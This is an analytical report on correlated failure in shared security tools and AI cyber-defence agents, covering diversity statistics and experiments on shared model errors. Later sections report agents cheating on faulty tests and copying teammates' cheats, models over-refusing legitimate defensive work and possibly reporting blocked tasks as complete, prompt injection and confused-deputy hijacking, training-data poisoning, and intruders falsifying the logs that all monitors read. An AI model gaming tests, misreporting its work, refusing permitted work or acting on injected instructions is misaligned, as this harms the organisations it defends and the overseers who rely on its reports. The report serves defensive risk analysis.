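Automated diversity, such as rearranging a program's memory, works well against many worms, but it would probably have made no difference in any of the four main cases. It does not protect seeds stolen from RSA. SolarWinds' customers would still have received the backdoor along with the rest of Orion. Kaseya's worst flaw exposed login credentials, and CrowdStrike's sensor would still have tried to read a value that was not there. As the workshop report acknowledged, automated diversity also tends to turn a takeover into a crash, and a crash in a kernel driver can bring down the whole machine.

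### A thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different security tool, and each tool has an independent 2% chance per year of a failure that disables the firm using it. Now suppose all the firms switch to one tool from a better vendor, with a 1% chance per year of such a failure.

| | 1,000 separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails in a year | 2% | 1% |
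| Average number of failures a year | 20 | 10 |
| Failures in a typical year | 11 to 29 | None |
| Chance that 50 or more firms fail in one year | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

The shared tool halves the average number of failures to ten a year, but all 1,000 firms fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. The chance of at least one mass failure over 20 years is about 18%.

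Which arrangement is better depends on whether a failure does more harm when everybody else has failed too. If the harm is the same, the shared tool is clearly better, because it averages ten failures a year rather than twenty. If a failure in the bad year does more than twice as much harm as an isolated one, the separate tools are better. A factor of two seems plausible, since hospitals that fail on the same day can't take each other's patients.

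A firm choosing for itself has reason to adopt the shared tool, because the tool cuts its own risk from 2% to 1% and most of the extra harm from failing together falls on patients, customers and other firms. So 1,000 firms can each decide sensibly and still end up with an arrangement that nobody would have chosen for the whole group.

The example uses invented rates and exaggerates the contrast, since most real markets lie between its two extremes. Separate tools often contain the same free software or run on the same version of Windows, so their failures are not fully independent. A shared tool also rarely fails for everyone. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Macs, Linux machines or anything that was switched off.

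### Why more customers do not average the risk away

Statisticians describe the middle ground with a correlation, r. It is 0 if two firms' failures are unrelated and 1 if the firms always fail together. If each of N firms has a chance p of failing, and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the share that fails is:

p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

The variance measures how far the share of firms that fail tends to be from its average. That share is the average of N values, each 1 if a firm fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each firm contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of their sum, and each ordered pair of different firms contributes rp(1 − p). There are N firms and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and averaging divides both contributions by N². As N grows, the firms' own contribution therefore shrinks towards zero, while the pairs' contribution approaches rp(1 − p).

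With p at 1% and no correlation between failures, the standard deviation of the share of firms failing is about 0.3 percentage points for 1,000 firms and 0.01 points for a million. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.16 points for 1,000 firms and 3.15 for a million. The extra 999,000 firms barely reduce the variation, and the share failing is about as unpredictable as it would be among ten independent firms.

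The formula also gives a rough measure of how diverse a market is. If a tool's failure disables all its customers, and different tools fail independently at the same rate, then r is roughly the chance that two firms picked at random use the same tool. The squares of IDC's 2024 market shares for Microsoft (28.6%) and CrowdStrike (16.8%) add up to 0.11, and smaller vendors would add a little more. On these assumptions, the market is no more diverse than one divided equally among nine vendors. However, shares of sales only approximate shares of customers, and a firm may use more than one product.

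Schneier thought that in monoculture terms "two is little better than one", but that seems too pessimistic for outages. If two independent tools split the 1,000 firms evenly and each tool has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of ten firms a year still have an outage, but the chance that all of them have one in the same year drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. This matters because a region is much better off with half its hospitals working than with none.

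The variance can be the same for many moderately bad years as for one catastrophic year, although a government would prepare for them very differently. The correlation is also hard to measure before the disaster. An analyst who watched the 1,000 firms with the shared tool for ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and the data would then give no sign that the firms were likely to fail together.

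### Three tools in one firm

Diversity looks worse for a single organisation, because each extra tool may give an intruder another way in. Suppose a firm runs three security tools on its network, each with a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in. If the chances are independent, the firm's annual risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, compared with 1% for one tool.

The calculation assumes that an intruder needs to compromise only one tool, which is often true of privileged software. It would be wrong for tools that must agree before acting, such as two consoles that must both approve a mass wipe. An intruder would then need to compromise both, and with independent 1% chances the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The calculation would also be wrong if the tools shared a flaw, because the intruder would have fewer distinct ways in and the firm's total risk would be between 1% and 3%. It also leaves out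 the possibility that the extra tools would catch intruders that a single tool would miss.

Much of the disagreement between Geer and his critics comes from confusing these two settings. A country benefits when different firms use different tools, because one failure then disables fewer of them. A firm that installs every tool itself gives attackers more ways in. A country can have diversity among firms without diversity within them if each firm runs one well-maintained product and its competitors run others. Even then, an attack on one firm can reach others because firms trust one another's networks. The intruders at Lockheed Martin reportedly came in through a supplier.

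### What an attacker gains

The models so far treat the chance of failure as fixed, which suits accidents. CrowdStrike's engineers did not become more likely to mismatch two numbers as the company gained customers. An attacker, however, can choose a vendor because it has many customers.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, models an attacker's choice between a shared system and a single, less protected target. The paper is about large groups of AI agents that all run on one underlying model, but the reasoning applies to any shared product. Attacking the shared system costs more and carries a greater risk of arrest or retaliation, but the attacker's gain grows with every customer while the cost stays the same. Above some number of customers, the shared system becomes the better target.

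For example, suppose that breaking into a vendor costs $600,000, counting the risk of getting caught, and yields $1,000 from each customer. Breaking into one firm directly costs $20,000 and yields $100,000, a profit of $80,000. The vendor is the more profitable target once it has more than 680 customers. Doubling the cost of breaking into the vendor raises the threshold to 1,280. An attacker who mainly wants to cause damage, and doesn't much care about money or arrest, will target a vendor with far fewer customers.

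If a vendor's yearly chance of compromise rose in proportion to its customers, from 1% at 1,000 firms to 2% at 2,000, the shared tool would lose its advantage even on the average number of failures. Nobody knows how the chance actually changes as a vendor grows. A larger vendor is a more valuable target, but it can also afford better security, which would make it harder to compromise.

An attacker doesn't always gain more by compromising a vendor with more customers. The SVR exploited only a small fraction of the networks it could enter through Orion, so the 10,000th customer was worth almost nothing to it. Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that the gain grows with the number of customers fits attackers who want to destroy things, or who can automate theft, much better than it fits spies.

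They also use the model to warn that a long record of small, survivable attacks is weak evidence of the risk from the rare attacker who wants to bring down everything at once. Most recorded attacks come from criminals looking for easy money, who tend to avoid the best-defended shared systems. The argument is sound if such attackers exist and can succeed, but the model assumes both and gives no way to estimate how likely either is.

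### When the builder and the checker find the same cases hard

Multiplying a builder's error rate by a checker's miss rate usually underestimates how often a vendor will release a flawed update. For example, if the builder introduces a flaw in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of flaws, this method predicts that 0.5% of cases will go out with a flaw. Eckhardt and Lee showed in the 1980s why such estimates are usually too low, using programs that separate teams had written to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their result to a builder and a checker.

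Some cases are harder than others. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a particular case, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Writing E for the average over all cases, the share of cases in which a flaw escapes both is:

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive when the cases that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker, and zero when the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Invented numbers show how much it can matter:

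| | Easy cases (90% of the total) | Hard cases (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder makes a flaw | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Checker misses it | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Flaw escapes both | 0.05% | 22.55% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the builder's and checker's average failure rates gives 5 escaped flaws per 1,000 cases, but 23 escape. The covariance between their failure rates across cases accounts for the other 18. It arises because both struggle with the same tenth of the cases, even though they never communicated and their mistakes on any single case are independent.

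Ghanem argues that AI models make this worse. A model that reviews code written by a related model is prone to accept the flaws the other tends to write, because the same training shaped what both classify as normal. Hiring a different company to check the code doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because both companies may have licensed the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the observed escape rate by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example that ratio is 4.6. Later experiments have looked for such shared errors in human programmers and in AI models.

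The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller, who extended the theory, showed that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose the checker in the example missed 11% of flaws in the easy cases but only 1% in the hard ones. It would still miss 10% on average, yet only 1.4 flaws per 1,000 would escape. A checker can achieve this by being good at what the builder is bad at, even if its overall record is no better. A simple program that counted CrowdStrike's fields and values would have been a check of this kind, because a program can easily detect a mismatch that people overlook.

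The formula fails if the checker's mistakes depend directly on the builder's. A reviewer who reads the builder's confident explanation first may accept a flaw they would otherwise have caught, which would make the real escape rate higher than the formula gives. The averages also hold only if cases arrive in their usual mix. An attacker who knows where both parties are weak will send only hard cases, and in the example more than a fifth of those get through.

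### Fleets of AI agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee also ask what happens when many AI agents run on one model and something goes wrong with it, such as a bad update. They assume that each agent causes some harm independently and that a shared shock occasionally hits all of them. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes.

In one illustration, each agent causes 0.15 units of harm on average by itself, and there is a 3% chance of a shock that adds 1 unit to every agent's harm. The average harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.18. In a very large fleet, the agents' separate mistakes average out, so the worst 5% of outcomes include every shock. Shocks make up three-fifths of that 5%, so the expected shortfall, which is the average harm per agent in those outcomes, is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. Adding more agents never brings it below 0.75. A simulation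 with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers to illustrate the shape of the result. They fitted none of them to real systems, and they call that fitting the main unsolved problem. The basic result is unsurprising, because adding more of the same agents doesn't help in a model that assumes a shock to all of them. The model is more useful for showing what would help. Their formula for irreversible harm includes the share of the fleet exposed to the shock, which a staged rollout reduces. With their numbers, exposing a tenth of the fleet instead of all of it lowers the floor from 0.304 to about 0.04. The basic result would fail if the agents responded so differently to the same fault that no single shock could hit most of them.

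If an attacker causes the shock and tries harder when there is more to gain, the floor rises with the size of the fleet. In another illustration, it rises from 0.16 for a single agent to 1.15 for a very large fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee show that AI monitors guarding such a fleet face the same limit as the 1,000 firms when the monitors all run on one model. When a system averages the readings of N monitors whose errors have a correlation r, the variance of the combined error is r + (1 − r)/N times the variance of one monitor's error. At a correlation of 0.3, five monitors reduce the variance to 44% of one monitor's, and a hundred reduce it only to 31%. In their example, the monitors all read the same activity log, so an intruder who falsifies the log deceives every monitor, however many there are.

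Correlated errors slow detection but don't prevent it. It is worse if no monitor measures what has changed. Suppose every monitor counts the destructive commands a coding agent issues, but none records their targets. If the agent switched from deleting test files to deleting the live product at the same rate, a thousand of these monitors would miss the change, but a single monitor that recorded targets would detect it.

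The formula for monitors assumes that the system averages their readings. A system that raised the alarm whenever any monitor did would behave differently and probably have more false alarms, but it would still miss any attack that every monitor missed. The limit would disappear if the monitors' errors were unrelated, which probably requires different sources of information as well as different models.

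Using different models may not be enough to stop agents from failing together. In another mathematical model, the agents share nothing but copy one another more when conditions are bad, so the harm they cause rises and falls together. With the chosen values, the worst 5% of outcomes average 0.29 units of harm, compared with 0.17 overall. This danger exists only if agents defer to each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee describe as a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

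In the model, a defender facing a capable enough attacker should spend nothing on detection and put the whole budget into prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action. This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the attacker has a fixed amount of effort, so better detection redirects that effort towards actions that monitors can't catch but never deters the attacker. The second is that an irreversible action happens instantly, before any monitor can react.

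The second assumption is reasonable for a single irreversible payment, but it fits the Stryker attack poorly. Each wipe may have been impossible to stop, but the wiping reportedly went on for three hours, so a monitor that detected the first thousand wipes could have saved most of the other devices. Requiring a second approval would still have been better, because it would not have depended on anyone noticing the attack in time.

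## Experiments with AI models that write, check and defend software

The formulas for shared failure need a realistic value for the correlation between errors. Experiments can supply one, at least for laboratory tasks, and researchers have measured it in human programmers and, more recently, in AI models.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

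Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

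The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs.

The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared university does not explain the excess. The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of the two cases. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern.

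Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. The two had drawn modest conclusions from the experiment, which covered one small problem with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They accepted that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently.

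### The same test with AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests and was then run on the million inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
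|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | At least 18 |

The agents look better on most rows, but the last one is worrying. The count of shared failures treats an input that defeats two programs the same as one that defeats eighteen. In 1986 most shared failures involved only two or three programs. The totals that Ron and colleagues published imply that 18 of the agents' 48 programs failed together on the same 419 inputs. (They do not give the figure of 18, but it reproduces their voting results almost exactly.)

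The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in programs from different agent systems and in different languages.

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, taking the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, which it is, but mainly against failures peculiar to one program. One very bad program accounts for 218 of the 387, and in any group the other two members could outvote it. Nearly all the remaining failures came from groups in which two of the three programs had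 made the geometry mistake, so voting could not help.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages. Among programs that passed a few basic tests, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 91% of five-program groups. That improvement was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five programs came from one model.

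Changing the model helped, but rewording the request made almost no difference. No pairing of models beat the best model working alone. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that programs failing on different inputs often had the same underlying fault, so counting shared failures can miss some of the similarity between programs.

These tasks are very different from defending a network. A contest problem has one right answer and mistakes harm nobody, whereas a deployed defender has to decide on partial evidence whether a login is suspicious, and may not learn for months whether it was right. Nogueira and colleagues argue that failures are most likely to be independent on clear, self-contained problems, so they should be more correlated in real software. That may be true of code, but defenders at different companies would see different data, while the programs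 in these experiments all received identical inputs. Accidental failures might therefore be less correlated than in the experiments, though an attacker could remove this difference by sending every defender the same input.

### Whether better models make the same mistakes

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but other strong models may make the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for shared mistakes in 130 models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

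Raw agreement is misleading, because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. Goel and colleagues therefore started from a measure that removes chance agreement:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

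If the two models matched on 91% of questions, the measure would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in the same band from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

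Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where the stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways. Both results may be right. Weak programmers, whether human or AI, make the same simple errors, and a better model avoids those. Neither study included the most capable models of 2026, so neither shows which trend holds for them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

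Under the formula for averaging monitors, n judges with a correlation of r provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 therefore provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote among the three was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely better than their average of 92%. On a second set of 300 pairs, which tested judgements about safety, the vote was right on 68%, compared with 71% for the average judge.

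Buying from different companies did not solve the problem, because errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers as among three Google models. The errors of leading models had little in common with those of small open models, and a panel that mixed the two groups provided nearly as much evidence as four independent judges. But the small models were wrong so often that the mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the three leading models on the first set. An organisation that wants a second opinion on its AI defender may have to accept either a less accurate checker or one that tends to make the same mistakes as the defender.

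Part of the measured similarity in the judges' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, three good judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. This affects accurate judges more, because they make few real errors and the false ones are a larger share of their total. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on a different task, rough numerical estimation, and found correlations of about 0.65 between different models' errors. Removing doubtful answers from the key changed the average errors by only about 5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research.

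When models answer the same questions, correlations between 0.4 and 0.8 in their errors are common. These values may not hold for security work, because picking the better of two chatbot replies is a different task from deciding whether a command to disconnect a server is justified. Still, several measurements are now evidence against any company plan that assumes two AI systems will make independent errors.

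### Cheating that spreads between agents

The experiments described so far kept the models apart, but agents that work as a team can copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose plans were on record before the data came in. Together they covered six models and about 20,000 submissions.

The agents had to solve programming problems, and one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

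*The Cat Anomaly #4* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a team experiment in which agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it showed only legitimate work. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents broke the rule even though an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat.

Vaid also arranged 256 agents in networks. After he planted one violation, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, though warnings from honest agents limited the spread.

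Imitation explains only part of the cheating. In teams whose record was still empty, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had anyone to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents who see a teammate succeed by cheating seem to learn largely that cheating will be accepted.

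An informal test by a software engineer fits this reading. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. Results also depend heavily on the model. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

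Similar behaviour has appeared outside experiments designed to produce it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on unsolved mathematical problems. One agent found a weakness in the program that checked proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for techniques found fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

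In another incident from 2026, agents passed improper methods to each other through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the methods spread, because agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem by controlling what each agent saw.

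For a team of AI defenders, a target for closing alerts quickly might be the equivalent of a faulty test. If one agent marks a suspicious program as harmless and the shared record lists the closed alert as a success, other agents could learn to do the same. An intruder would then benefit at every organisation that uses the record. This is an extrapolation from Vaid's experiments, in which the agents wrote short programs and could not alter a live computer. In most of the experiments, he also planted the first cheat himself. A real defender might behave better if its operator rewards it for accuracy, or worse if nobody notices the missed intrusions.

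### Hostile text in the data

An AI defender has to read material that attackers wrote, including emails, file names and the contents of malicious programs. A language model receives this material in the same form as its instructions, so attackers can try to include text that changes what the model does, a technique called prompt injection. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how such text can redirect an agent's plan, cause it to misuse its tools, or stay in its memory and affect later tasks. Prompt injection is more serious for an agent with permission to run commands than for a chatbot, because the agent may run the wrong command rather than just give a bad answer.

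Models can also misjudge hostile material that contains no instructions. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Ghanem, Ullah and colleagues asked eight models whether code contained security flaws. One kind of cosmetic edit reversed GPT-4's verdict in about a sixth of cases, and another did so in about a quarter. An attacker who found such an edit might make dangerous code look safe.

That experiment tested an old model's assessments, and its edits contained no instructions to the model, so it is weak evidence about how often attackers could take over a current security agent. A deployed product may filter the model's input, and a fixed rule may block the most dangerous commands regardless of the model's output. But attackers can also keep trying against a deployed product. If many organisations run the same model with the same instructions, an attacker can practise on one copy and then use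 whatever works on the rest. The attack's reach would resemble that of the flaw in Kaseya's servers, although text that works on one copy may not work every time.

### Defenders that refuse to help

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, but defenders often need to discuss the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on defenders using 2,390 legitimate requests from an American student competition in which teams protect live systems from professional attackers.

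The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was much higher for some important jobs: 43.8% for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into) and 34.3% for analysing malware. No model refused to help with reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. Requests that mentioned permission had a refusal rate of 21.8%, which fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the mention. They suggest that the models had learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. The 50% refusal rate they report for requests with both a security word and a claim of permission deserves little weight, because the other published rates imply that only about ten requests had both.

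If a model refuses to help a student, the student can rephrase the question or do the job by hand. An AI agent working unattended may stop, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it might even report the task as complete. If thousands of organisations relied on that model, they could all lose its help on the same day, either because the description of a new attack triggered refusals or because an update made the model more cautious. As with CrowdStrike's faulty file, nobody would have to break in to cause the failure.

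The study did not test for that kind of simultaneous failure. Of its three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so an organisation with a second model might often have got an answer. The refusal counts also included vague replies and advice to consult a professional. Companies that sell AI defenders can test for refusals before release and adjust the model, which the students could not do. The 43.8% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a current product, but the experiment shows that safety training can disable a defender in the tasks where it is most useful.

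### Where AI defence has done well

The best-known success is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, automated systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to Ghanem, the finalists found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 real, previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

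The 18 real flaws are the most persuasive evidence, because nobody had planted them for the systems to find. Scores on prepared tests can be badly wrong. Ghanem cites a model that scored 68% on a popular test of flaw-finding but about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. The total of 54 combines the work of several finalists, so it does not show how well any single system would have protected anyone.

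Agents have produced stronger results since then. In the 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, OpenAI's Codex agents made 15 attempts, and 11 of their programs passed the first 200 tests. All 11 then handled all of the million inputs correctly, so a vote among any three of them could not improve the result. Fewer than a quarter of the 1986 students wrote a program with no failures. The comparison may favor the agents, because the specification had been public for decades and solutions to it may have been in their models' training data.

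Mistakes in defence are also easiest to contain when the work is writing or repairing code, because developers can test a patch, release it in stages and withdraw it if it fails. An agent that deletes files or cuts off a hospital's login server affects the live system immediately. DARPA's contestants did not have to decide whether to interrupt a service in use, and no opponent was trying to mislead them while they worked.

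## How far the four cases apply to a defensive AI

Security companies already sell AI agents that can act on their customers' computers. The products on sale in late 2026 share many parts with the ones that failed in the four cases, so most of the old failures could occur in a similar form. Some would be easier to repair, and others would be harder to notice.

### What the products may do in late 2026

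CrowdStrike's AgentWorks lets customers build security agents by describing a task in ordinary language. The agents use the data that Falcon sensors collect, and a companion product lets them also act in other companies' systems. According to CrowdStrike's *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC*, one manufacturer has agents that hunt for intruders in its industrial equipment and write repair scripts. Each agent has a limited range of actions, a spending cap and a record of its decisions. CrowdStrike says analysts "stay in command", but names no action that always needs their approval.

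Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) announced Project Perception, now called Microsoft Perception, which entered public preview on 3 August. Its red agents simulate attacks, its blue agents investigate alerts, and its green agents repair weaknesses. They act through "actuators", links to Microsoft's security products that can, for example, contain a threat. Microsoft says the agents run with least privilege and ask a person before critical actions, but does not list those actions. It says in one place that the green agents fix problems and in another that they recommend fixes, so how much they do alone may depend on the customer's settings.

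Google released a similar product, AI Threat Defense, in May 2026. It also has red, blue and green agents, which come from the security company Wiz, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

None of these is quite a broad-authority defensive AI, because each customer decides what the agents may do on its own systems. But the vendor supplies the platform to all its customers, so a platform failure could affect many of them even if no single agent could. Vendors expect the limits on agents to loosen. David Weston of Microsoft said the company still has to "earn the right" to make the agents more autonomous (Axios, *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, 2026). *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) notes that fixed rules and human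 oversight still tightly constrain most real deployments.

### Stolen credentials and stolen weights

RSA held secrets for thousands of organisations, and the operator of a defensive AI might similarly hold the keys its agents use to log in to customers' systems. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that intruders can steal such keys when organisations share them among agents, never change them or protect them badly. The thief can then act as a trusted agent and is not bound by any limits on the model's own behaviour.

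A stolen agent key could be more dangerous than a stolen SecurID seed. The attackers who breached RSA still needed a user's name and PIN, but an agent has no PIN, so its key may be all an attacker needs. But an agent key is much easier to replace. RSA had to manufacture and ship new tokens, whereas an operator can issue new keys electronically or use keys that expire within minutes.

A thief might instead copy the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Stolen weights cannot be used to log in to anything, but the thief could run a private copy of the defender and keep disguising a malicious program until the copy failed to detect it. This resembles computing SecurID codes without the token, except that the copy would not exactly match the real product, which also has its own instructions, fixed rules and data about the customer. Some attackers may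 not need to steal the weights, because AgentWorks runs on models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic, and an attacker can practise on any of them that is open to the public.

### Poisoned training data

The intruders at SolarWinds changed Orion while a build server was compiling it. Training a model is a comparable step because it turns data into weights, and someone who corrupts the data can change what the model treats as harmless. The vendor would then sign and ship the model, and every signature check would pass. The model might also do well in tests and misjudge only files with a certain mark, much as SUNBURST stayed inactive on machines where analysts might see it.

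Poisoning would be harder to find in a model than in Orion. SolarWinds now builds its software three times and compares the results, but if a model's training data were poisoned, every version trained on that data could have the same fault. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code, either. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, wrote in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights.

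On the other hand, a poisoned model can do less by itself than SUNBURST, which carried out its makers' commands directly. A model can only output a request for an action, which separate software, often called a harness, then performs or rejects. If the harness has no way to delete files, the model can't delete them either, whatever its training data contained.

Attackers might be able to poison a defensive model without breaking into the vendor. CrowdStrike says that every intrusion its staff investigate makes Falcon smarter for all customers. This is a benefit, but it also means that activity on one customer's machines can influence decisions on everyone else's. An intruder could behave misleadingly at one company in the hope that the vendor would draw the wrong conclusion. CrowdStrike's experts label much of the data, which makes this harder.

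The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests that an organisation that suspects a model is poisoned should go back to an earlier version and check its behaviour before switching it on again. That works if somebody is suspicious and a clean version still exists, but Orion's customers ran the backdoor for almost nine months before anyone told them.

### Hijacked instructions

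The five countries' agencies describe an imaginary agent that installs patches on a company's devices and has permission to change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that the insider had no permission to alter.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. The result looks like the attacks through Kaseya VSA and, reportedly, Intune. The command arrives by the normal route from a trusted account, and the logs record what looks like routine work by an authorised agent.

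Misleading an agent takes less access than taking over a console. REvil needed a flaw in VSA, and Stryker's intruders seem to have needed an administrator's account, but an attacker may be able to reach an agent that reads email by sending it a message. The attack is less dependable, though, because hostile text often fails, whereas a console carries out every valid command. At a hypothetical success rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who sent ten messages to each of 5,000 organisations should expect about 50 successes, close to the number of customers that REvil compromised directly.

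Human approval would help, but its value depends on the size and number of the requests. An administrator who sees one request to wipe 80,000 devices will probably refuse it. The same person may approve a small harmful request among hundreds of sensible ones, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists oversight fatigue among the risks of AI in defence. A fixed limit on wipes per hour does not depend on a reviewer's attention, so it would be a useful addition as long as the agent cannot change it.

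### A faulty model update

A vendor could also ship a bad model by mistake. A new version might classify a harmless Windows file as malware, or treat ordinary maintenance as an attack, and agents at thousands of organisations would make the same wrong decision.

AgentWorks customers can test each new version of an agent on a fixed set of data before they use it. This is a sensible precaution, but a fixed set can miss faults. CrowdStrike also used a fixed set of 12 test cases for its named-pipe template, and none of them included a specific value in the 21st field.

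A faulty model would probably be harder to notice than the faulty file of July 2024, which crashed machines almost at once. Cloudflare's older traffic software is a closer comparison, because in November 2025 it kept running while giving every visitor the same wrong score. A staged rollout would catch such an error only if the vendor monitored the agents' decisions as well as the machines' health. One warning sign would be machines in the first ring disconnecting from the network five times as often as the rest.

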